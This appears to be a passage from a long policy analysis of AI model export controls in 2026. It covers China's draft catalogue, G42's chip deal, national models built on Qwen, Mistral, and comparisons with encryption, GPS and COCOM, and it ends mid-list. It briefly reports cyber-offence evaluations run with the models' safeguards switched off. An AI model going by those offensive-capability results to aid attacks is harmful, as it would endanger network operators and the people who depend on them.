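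ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with this kind of registration system, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. MOFCOM gives a similar reason, and says the system is also meant to guard against risky exports in the meantime.

The Manus sale fits the trigger for foreign control almost exactly. ChinaTalk concludes that a start-up could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters. The trigger covers only technology in China, but transferring the technology to a Singapore company first would itself be an export that the founder had to register. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions, since a foreign fund can gain substantial influence over a company without buying a majority stake.

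### What Beijing is trying to achieve

The ministry first cites misuse to explain the controls, saying that attackers could use the listed malicious-code techniques against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and that these techniques would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. This explains the bans on cyber tools but not the rules on large models, because a criminal group could use a covered model through an app or download it once the developer had published it. A ministry mainly worried about misuse would also be unlikely to promise automatic licences for open weights, because theirs is the only form of release that nobody can undo.

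Protecting intellectual property is a better explanation for those rules. ChinaTalk puts the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and clusters mainly in this category. It quotes Xi Jinping's 2020 statement that "Intellectual property protection weighs on national security", so officials may not see the two aims as separate. A developer that publishes its weights gives away a finished model but keeps the knowledge needed to build the next one, and the draft protects that knowledge. Similarly, under the biomedical entries, a Chinese company could license its gene therapy platform to foreigners but could not sell them the platform itself.

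Others see the draft as a bargaining chip. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a report in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, presents it as a counterattack on American chip controls. MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the revision was "more than routine maintenance", because China has a growing edge in all three industries.

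China has usually retaliated through its controls on dual-use goods rather than through the catalogue. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, says Beijing has used the dual-use controls against the United States by restricting critical minerals, while the catalogue has quietly governed civilian know-how since 2001. The ministries did use the catalogue to retaliate in 2020, when they added recommendation algorithms to it during the dispute over TikTok.

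The draft would give Beijing little leverage over Washington today. The leading American developers have their own models, and foreign companies that rely on Chinese ones can keep the weights they have downloaded. Beijing's leverage would grow if those companies came to depend on each new Chinese release, because MOFCOM could then decide who received the next one. MOFCOM already plans to favor some countries by easing exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated.

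Observers abroad fear that Beijing means to end the open release of China's best models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The draft does not require developers to stop publishing, and MOFCOM says it wants to encourage them. But developers can now publish a model without permission, and under the draft they would need a licence, even if it were granted automatically. If officials later wanted to hold back a particular model, they would probably only have to stop granting its licence automatically. Akin notes that MOFCOM has not yet released all the details of these easier licensing procedures.

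This evidence suggests that the draft is mainly an attempt to keep private know-how in China. It would also give MOFCOM power over open release, though the ministry shows no sign of wanting to use it yet.

### How Chinese developers reacted

MOFCOM says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Leading developers complied quickly. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad had been using DeepSeek's models long before the registration, so it did not open a new market.

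Neither company was listed as having released a model above 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered larger new models, expected to meet the top-ten test, or been cautious. The announcement was also good publicity for the ministry. Two prominent companies got through the process within six days, but a small developer with no contacts in Beijing may take longer.

ChinaTalk observes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rule is issued. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by 22 October. The timing is consistent with that incentive, but Z.ai had less reason to hurry than Moonshot or Alibaba because it then had no model above 2 trillion parameters.

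Comments closed on 15 November, the same day that BIS released its rule on rented chips. The registration duty has no fixed end date and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Chinese developers kept publishing in the meantime. In late November China Telecom, a state-owned company, released Xing4.1-Preview, an open-weight model that it had pretrained on Huawei chips. On 1 December DeepSeek announced that it had published DeepInfer, its software for running models efficiently on the same family of chips.

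These releases are only weak evidence of how MOFCOM will treat the largest models. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) gives Xing4.1-Preview's size as 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. By the formula above, China Telecom would have had to train it on almost 1,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. GLM-5.5 would be a better test, if Z.ai publishes its weights.

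### Travel limits on researchers

A researcher who takes a job abroad can carry training methods out of China without transferring a file. None of the three specific triggers for registration covers this, since they concern ownership, licensing and control. The authorities would have to rely on China's exit and entry law.

The temporary restrictions on Manus's chief executive and chief scientist show that officials will keep particular AI specialists in China during a dispute. But both men were founders whose company was under investigation, so their case is poor evidence of a general rule for the engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

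## Developers outside the United States and China

American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 35, while no other country produced more than eight, according to a Stanford count cited by the National Law Review. Developers elsewhere mostly train on American chips, and many start from a Chinese or American open-weight model. An Emirati company, a Singaporean national programme and a French start-up have handled this dependence in different ways.

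### G42 gives up China

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, builds data centres and sells cloud computing and AI services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the president. The company used to do business with both American and Chinese firms. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on its links to Huawei and other Chinese companies, and a leading member of Congress called for sanctions.

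BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China to avoid potentially punitive American measures. The company denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, but it sold its Chinese investments, including a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance. Total Telecom reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

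Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had sold its Chinese investments by then, but according to Business Standard it had only begun the long process of removing Chinese hardware. Under the deal, it promised to finish removing the hardware and to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that officials valued the deal for displacing Huawei. In July 2024, however, the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that American technology could still reach China through the partnership. The committee had found extensive ties between G42 and companies involved in Chinese surveillance and military research.

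G42's Emirati data centres contain only Western hardware, and their computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Semafor attributes these measures partly to the Cloud Act of 2018, which requires American technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. G42 was therefore trying to protect its customers' data from both the American and Chinese governments.

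### Chips until April 2027

G42 had cut ties with China, but the Trump administration reportedly left it out in October 2025 when it approved Nvidia exports to American companies' projects in the Emirates. A month later the administration cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, promised the company would match whatever it built in the Emirates with construction in the United States.

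The Emirates then fought alongside the United States against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes dozens of Emirati airstrikes and hundreds of intercepted missiles. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into the group of America's closest export control partners. Under the new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and its cloud division Core42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. By then they must have become "U.S. companies" or have applied to BIS to keep their status. BIS also approved eight American companies for their Emirati data centres without this condition. The eight, listed in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, include Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

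BIS did not define "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests that G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Before the rule, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September about a majority sale. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

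Selling control of G42 to Americans would damage part of its business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their legal and political control. Under American control, G42 would be subject to the Cloud Act, the US law its customers wanted to avoid. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

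The condition seems to do little for American security. Incorporating a chip's owner in Delaware does not make the chip harder to divert from Abu Dhabi, although American owners might supervise it more closely. The condition makes more sense as a way to extract something at each renewal or to obtain a stake in G42, two of the explanations experts gave EnterpriseAM. Critics also point to Tahnoon's business with the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of the Trumps' cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Emirates' part in the war would be enough to explain the better treatment, but not why G42 should become American.

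The November 2026 rule on rented chips changed less for the Emirates than it seems to. Holland & Knight list the country among those with a new licence requirement, which exempts preapproved entities. But BIS had already been enforcing such a requirement there under the worldwide controls left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, and it needed a separate provision for the Emirates once it repealed that rule.

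The limit on renting to Chinese companies matters more to G42. BIS wrote in July that approval does not override its end-use controls, and it placed the November limit among those controls. G42 can therefore import tens of thousands of chips without a licence, but not for a data centre that rents more than the equivalent of about 330 Nvidia B200s to Chinese companies.

### National models built on Qwen

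While G42 was replacing Chinese equipment, researchers in Abu Dhabi were building a model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released the new model, K2 Think, in September 2025. It was trained for step-by-step reasoning. Four weeks later, G42 was trying to convince Washington that its data centres contained no Chinese hardware.

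The conditions that reporters have described covered equipment, investments and the diversion of chips, but not Chinese models. There is some reason to treat the models differently from equipment. Huawei has to service and update its telecoms equipment, whereas a copy of Qwen is a file that runs without any connection to Alibaba, though it could still contain hidden flaws. Alibaba had published the Qwen models under a permissive licence, so the Emiratis did not have to promise the company anything in return.

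Singapore's government funds a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of South-east Asia, which global developers tend to neglect. The National Law Review reports that its flagship version moved to a Qwen3 base. This makes economic sense for a small country. Suppose that a programme takes a model with 32 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of regional text. (These figures are illustrative.) By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter and token, this takes

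6 × 3.2×10^10 × 10^11 ≈ 1.9×10^22 FLOP.

With 256 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the programme would finish in a little over two days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips more than 30 years. Building on Alibaba's base model gives Singapore a useful national model, but Singapore relies on Alibaba to publish the next base model, and Alibaba might need a licence to do so under China's draft export rules.

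Not every government accepts a foreign base model. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme because Naver had used components trained by others. South Korea wanted to be able to train models itself, while Singapore mainly needed a model that handles its region's languages well. Both aims are reasonable, but people use the same term, "sovereign AI", for both programmes.

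### Chip licences in Singapore

Under the November rule, exporters need an American licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore. The rule exempts American-owned buyers, so a Singaporean cloud company must wait for a licence that an American competitor in Singapore does not need. The requirement is unlikely to stop SEA-LION, which can use chips already in the country.

The United States also wants Singapore to police the trade. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five.

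Singapore's ministries replied that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to the country to break other countries' laws. The ministries were also talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Digital minister Josephine Teo said that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

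Teo had her own complaint about the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Singapore began investigating it in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested too. Investigators then asked the American server maker Supermicro about the machines involved and received very little help, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore is investigating whether someone made false declarations, which is an offence under its own law. If a company declares its shipments honestly, what the US calls diversion may be legal in Singapore, and Washington could see Singapore as tolerating evasion.

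### Mistral and the off switch

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, trains its own base models and publishes the weights of many of them. The National Law Review calls it the only laboratory outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier, but rates Mistral's flagship as a strong open-weight model, not a frontier one.

Mistral is only partly independent of the United States. In June 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its early investors included the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia and Microsoft later took stakes. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder. The United States relies on ASML's machines, which print the most advanced chips. Mistral's customers include the French armed forces ministry, the bank BNP Paribas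 and the shipping company CMA CGM, all of which can run its models on their own computers or on servers in Europe.

President Emmanuel Macron made the political case for such a company at the G7 summit in June 2026, days after Lutnick's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he objected that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, the National Law Review reports. He said doing so would harm American developers as well as the countries that depend on them.

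Lutnick could not simply send Mistral the same letter, because it is a French company, its published models are already on other people's computers, and weights trained in France are not American exports. For a time, however, the EAR could cover some foreign weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could apply to a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in a data centre that used American chips. BIS never enforced this provision and repealed it in November 2026. Washington can still restrict Mistral's future chip purchases. France is not among the countries that now need a licence for every shipment, but BIS could add it.

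American officials want Europe to rely on American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the State Department got 35 countries to sign a declaration on AI that summer as part of Pax Silica, its effort to build an American-led supply chain for chips and AI. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Chinese developers put commercial pressure on Mistral. A European company that wants model weights it can keep can download Qwen or Kimi for free, and the best Chinese open models are probably stronger than Mistral's. Mistral therefore has to appeal to customers who distrust both the American and Chinese governments, or who want a supplier they can sue in a European court.

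### Reactions to the June order

Other governments and companies drew much the same lesson as Macron. The European Union stressed digital sovereignty. Elly Rostoum wrote in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, that the order had shown that the United States can unilaterally use access to AI as a foreign policy tool, with immediate global effect. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, was more cautious. He told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through trusted partners and that it was too early to judge the order's effect.

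Competitors quickly took advantage. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The order may have prompted the marketing, but training and testing a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day.

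They also cite the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and Chinese models are cheap, so the order can explain little of the rise. OpenRouter's customers are also atypical, since large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider.

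### Legal risks of American and Chinese models

A company that builds on a hosted American model risks losing it without notice, even if it buys access through a large cloud provider. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June, customers of the cloud platforms lost the models at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. Most customers also had no contractual remedy. The National Law Review overstates the difficulty when it adds that restoring access "requires a lawsuit", since by its own account the government reversed both the H20 ban and the Fable order without losing in court. But a hospital or a bank cannot plan around a reversal that may take three weeks or three months.

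Customers of an American provider also run the risk that G42's clients wanted to avoid, a demand for their data under the Cloud Act.

The risks of using a Chinese model depend on where it runs. If an engineer pastes controlled American chip designs into a chatbot hosted in China, the engineer's company has sent that technology to China and may have broken American export law. Running the downloaded weights on its own servers avoids this problem. The Little Tech Association, an American lobby for start-ups, asked the American government in July for stricter rules on models controlled or operated remotely by companies in adversary countries than on weights that users run themselves.

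Holding a model's weights locally does not remove every risk. Washington considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July and could return to them. A company that helps Alibaba train Qwen, rather than only using it, could also fall under the November rule, which covers training on a Chinese company's behalf. Beijing may restrict later versions, leaving users with an ageing model. The National Law Review concludes that a national model built on a foreign base inherits the legal exposure of that base. This applies to future versions and to cooperation with the original developer, but much less to weights already on a server in Singapore.

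### What smaller states can control

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states against competing to build frontier models. They recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access to the best foreign models, run their most sensitive work on domestic hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve and share expensive facilities with other countries. For critical services, they recommend two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, with an open-weight model as a fallback. Their rough cost estimates are low by industry standards.

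| What a state buys | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic hardware to run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off access |
| Legal control of data and power to audit | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| A fine-tuned national model | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local languages |
| Testing capacity and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge what it is using |

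The access guarantees would consist of published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. Such guarantees can be weak even for a favoured partner. The United Arab Emirates fought beside the United States and pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there, but obtained only nine months of free access for its main AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves note that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. Guarantees may be firmer if the smaller state can withhold something in return, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines.

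Hardware at home gives more protection, because a chip keeps working after its maker's government changes its policy. But a state still needs American licences to expand or replace its machines, and the machines remain vulnerable to physical attack. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore access to data held only in one of the affected zones.

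Keeping open weights in reserve requires some of this hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, so one installation for K3 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A government would need many installations to serve all its offices, but it could afford them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves and practise switching to them, since a download site can close as suddenly as a hosted service.

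Such a reserve is good enough for most office work but weaker in cybersecurity, where a state might need it most. In the British and American tests of July 2026, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. A country defending itself with K3 would be at a disadvantage against attackers with a better model. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary attackers would find those models less useful than the scores suggest.

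Pooling is the part of the proposal that is hardest to reconcile with Woodward and Rogoyski's own finding that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models independently. The European Union planned four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, and Xinhua reported in November that the number had grown to seven. Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of that size the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. If a site's processors were only as fast as H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Europe would then have enough hardware to train a frontier model by 2026 standards.

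European developers are trying to reach a standard that keeps rising. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. At those rates, it would grow about 14-fold or 43-fold in three years. Growth may be slowing, but the leaders already have far more computing power than a single gigafactory would provide. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example, has some 550,000 accelerators. European industry also pays about twice the American price for electricity and would still buy the chips from Nvidia. Better methods help Europe by halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In two years a developer could match today's models with an eighth of the computing power, but the leaders would have better models by then.

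Britain has accepted this position. It is expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a consortium of British companies is training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The British government does not claim that these investments will bring parity. British users lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else.

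## How controls on AI models differ from controls on goods

British users lost Fable 5 within hours because they had reached it only through Anthropic's servers. If they had owned Nvidia chips or a copy of Kimi K3's weights, no American order could have stopped those from working. A government can restrict chips, weights files, hosted access or engineers' knowledge, but a restriction that works well on one may do little to control another.

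Export law developed mainly around goods. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that American export powers assume the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, which fits a shipment of chips much better than a hosted model.

In the table below, withdrawing something means stopping the recipient from using it, and undoing a transfer means returning the recipient to the position they were in before it.

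| | Chip | Weights file | Hosted access | Engineers' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | Yes, exactly and almost for free | Not the model, but its answers can train a rival | Yes, by teaching, slowly and imperfectly |
| Can a government count it? | Yes | Only while few people hold it | It can count accounts, but not always tell who is behind them | No |
| Can the supplier withdraw it after delivery? | Rarely | No | Yes, the same day | No |
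| Who can enforce the control? | Manufacturers, exporters and customs officers | The developer, until the file gets out | The provider | Employers and border officials, in part |
| Can anyone undo a transfer? | By seizing the chip, though not the work it has done | No | No, the user keeps the answers | No |

### Fixed losses and unlimited copies

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI industry with the nuclear industry. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A government with the cooperation of those companies can track most of the supply. If it blocks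 a shipment of 10,000 chips, the buyer has to replace all 10,000.

Weights are different because the sender still has the file after sending it. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer Kimi K3's 1.4-terabyte file in

1.4×10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 1,100 seconds,

or under 20 minutes, and the recipient could then pass it on.

A control on weights therefore has to work almost perfectly. If smugglers get 1 per cent of a blocked shipment through, the buyer has 1 per cent of the chips. Suppose instead that 100 people can copy a secret weights file and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

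1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

and one leak is enough. (The figures are illustrative.) The developer can do more about this than a customs service can, by letting fewer people near the file. Officials may not even notice a transfer. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that transfers of software and data are much less visible to the authorities than shipments, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. It adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

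Hosted access is the easiest of the four to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in June. But closing an account does not remove what the customer has already learned or saved, and a rival that has been distilling the model keeps the training data it has collected.

Knowledge is harder still to control. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, but no rule can remove what the employee has already learned. Knowledge also weakens the other controls, because developers with better methods need fewer chips. For this reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would ban some research as well as limit computing power. It also mentions the gentler method of paying researchers well to work for the state, and cites Project Overcast, the American programme that recruited German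 scientists after the Second World War.

That method depends on people wanting to come. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

### Where the contrast is too simple

Model weights need hardware to run. People can copy Kimi K3 any number of times, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for each running copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, and concludes that governments should control the hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. It recommends adding limits on large training runs, model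 queries and cloud access.

Both arguments have some merit, because training a model takes far more chips than running one. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre may rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. That is far too few to train a flagship model, but enough for 11 installations of K3, if H100s are adequate to run it. Hardware controls can therefore slow the development of the next model and limit how many people a company can serve, but they cannot stop a well-funded group from running a model that is already public.

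Developers can use chips that are in another country. A Chinese developer that rents a processor in Malaysia never takes delivery of it, and the data centre can end the rental as quickly as Anthropic can close an account. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, but a chip's location does not show who is using it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious idea, in which hardware would also help to show that a set of chips had served only the purpose their owner reported. The key components of this design did not yet exist when the paper appeared.

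Some goods also depend on their supplier after delivery. In 2025 American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing their chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. Withholding maintenance takes effect more slowly than closing an account, but it also takes away part of what the customer has already bought.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 American law treated encryption software as a munition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history of the dispute by the think tank New America, explains that companies could rarely get a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The 128-bit keys that were standard in online commerce by 1999 had about 3×10^26 (2^88) times as many possible values as 40-bit keys, but were almost no extra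 burden for the user.

In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same text. Under the rule, he could export the book freely, but the disk was subject to strict controls. The Justice Department also spent three years investigating Philip Zimmermann, who had written the encryption program PGP, because foreigners had obtained it over the internet.

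Meanwhile, foreign companies met the demand for encryption. By June 1999, more than 500 of them, in nearly 70 countries, made or sold encryption products that were on average about as good as American ones. The Clinton administration loosened the controls in stages and removed most of the rest in January 2000.

The policy also created a security flaw. To get licences, some American companies had built weaker "export-grade" encryption into their products, and parts of it stayed in browsers and servers long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force secure web connections to use this weaker encryption.

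Published weights are much like PGP, since officials cannot get the copies back. The comparison is much weaker for models that do not exist yet. A competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer, but someone who reads a paper on K3's design still has to pay for an enormous training run. That is why hundreds of foreign companies could match American encryption, while only a few, nearly all of them Chinese, come close to the best American models.

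Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, but a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. Officials therefore have a better reason to accept a control that doesn't stop every leak for AI than they had for encryption.

### GPS and Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that this would end at midnight, making the signal up to ten times more accurate for civilians. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal (*Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website).

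Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. In February 1999 the European Commission called dependence on GPS a strategic problem because Europe did not control the system, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives European independence as the main reason for the project. A 2004 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, said there was no chance of the US shutting off GPS for Europe, and that many Americans suspected the real motive was commercial advantage or some control over American military activity. SpaceNews wrote that American officials had "gone hoarse" explaining that GPS was under joint civil and military oversight.

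Those assurances about Washington's intentions did not address the Europeans' worry about what it was able to do, so it is doubtful that lifting the June order after 18 days was enough to restore trust. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou at tens of billions of dollars, and think AI could lead to similar duplication.

Europeans have more reason to worry about AI than they had about GPS, because access to AI was actually cut off and their governments got no exemption. Hosted AI also gives Washington finer control, because Anthropic can refuse a single company and keep a record of what that company asked. GPS receivers only receive signals, so the satellites' operator does not know who is using them and cannot refuse individual customers.

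A lasting alternative to foreign AI models is much harder to build than one to GPS. Once Galileo worked, it would stay useful for many years, but a European frontier model would soon fall behind. However, Europe had to build its own satellites to become independent of GPS, while it can download existing models such as Qwen and Kimi. The AI equivalent of Galileo may therefore be a stored collection of weights from models developed elsewhere.

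### COCOM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) ran the West's technology embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of things they would not sell. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM's lessons for the chip controls, finds that the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists were short, and worse later.

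It is hard to say how long the embargo delayed Soviet technology. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both come from a department that wanted strict controls.

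The leaks are better documented. In the 1970s the members were asking for thousands of exceptions a year, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. In the most famous case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. A shipment of machines that make other things can therefore do more than a fixed amount of damage. Today's nearest equivalent is chipmaking equipment.

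Controls also spread under COCOM once officials tried to restrict knowledge. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued for protecting the know-how needed to design and make products more than the products themselves. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so the American lists grew, and in the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls for ordinary personal computers. China's draft catalogue, which restricts training methods but not apps, has a similar aim to the Bucy Report.

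*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. At one chemical plant, managers had British suppliers rewrite "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Chinese companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it, so an equally leaky embargo would probably delay China less than it delayed the Soviet Union.

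The comparison with Cold War export controls also fails in other ways. COCOM's members agreed on common lists, but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned. The United States has therefore imposed its controls on China by itself or with small groups of countries. The Soviet Union was also mainly a buyer of advanced computing, while Chinese developers give their models to America's customers. Finally, a lead of a few years mattered a great deal for submarines that would be in service for decades, but in AI the lead may last only months, so it is important to know who has to wait during that time.

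### Whom does withholding delay?

Hoefer describes two tests a government could use to decide whether to restrict a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Anthropic used this test to defend Fable 5. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, on the grounds that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. The second test is easier to apply because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

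Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the reasoning behind the first test into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it withholds them, sophisticated adversaries (S), such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model or use a rival's release. Scattered defenders (D), such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, look for one too. The main variables are these:

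- T_S and T_D are the times until each group has an adequate substitute.
- λ_S and λ_D are the yearly rates at which they obtain one, so the average wait is 1/λ years.
- q is how much the model adds to what a group can do.
- t is the number of years since the decision.
- ρ is the discount rate, which makes later access count for less than earlier access.

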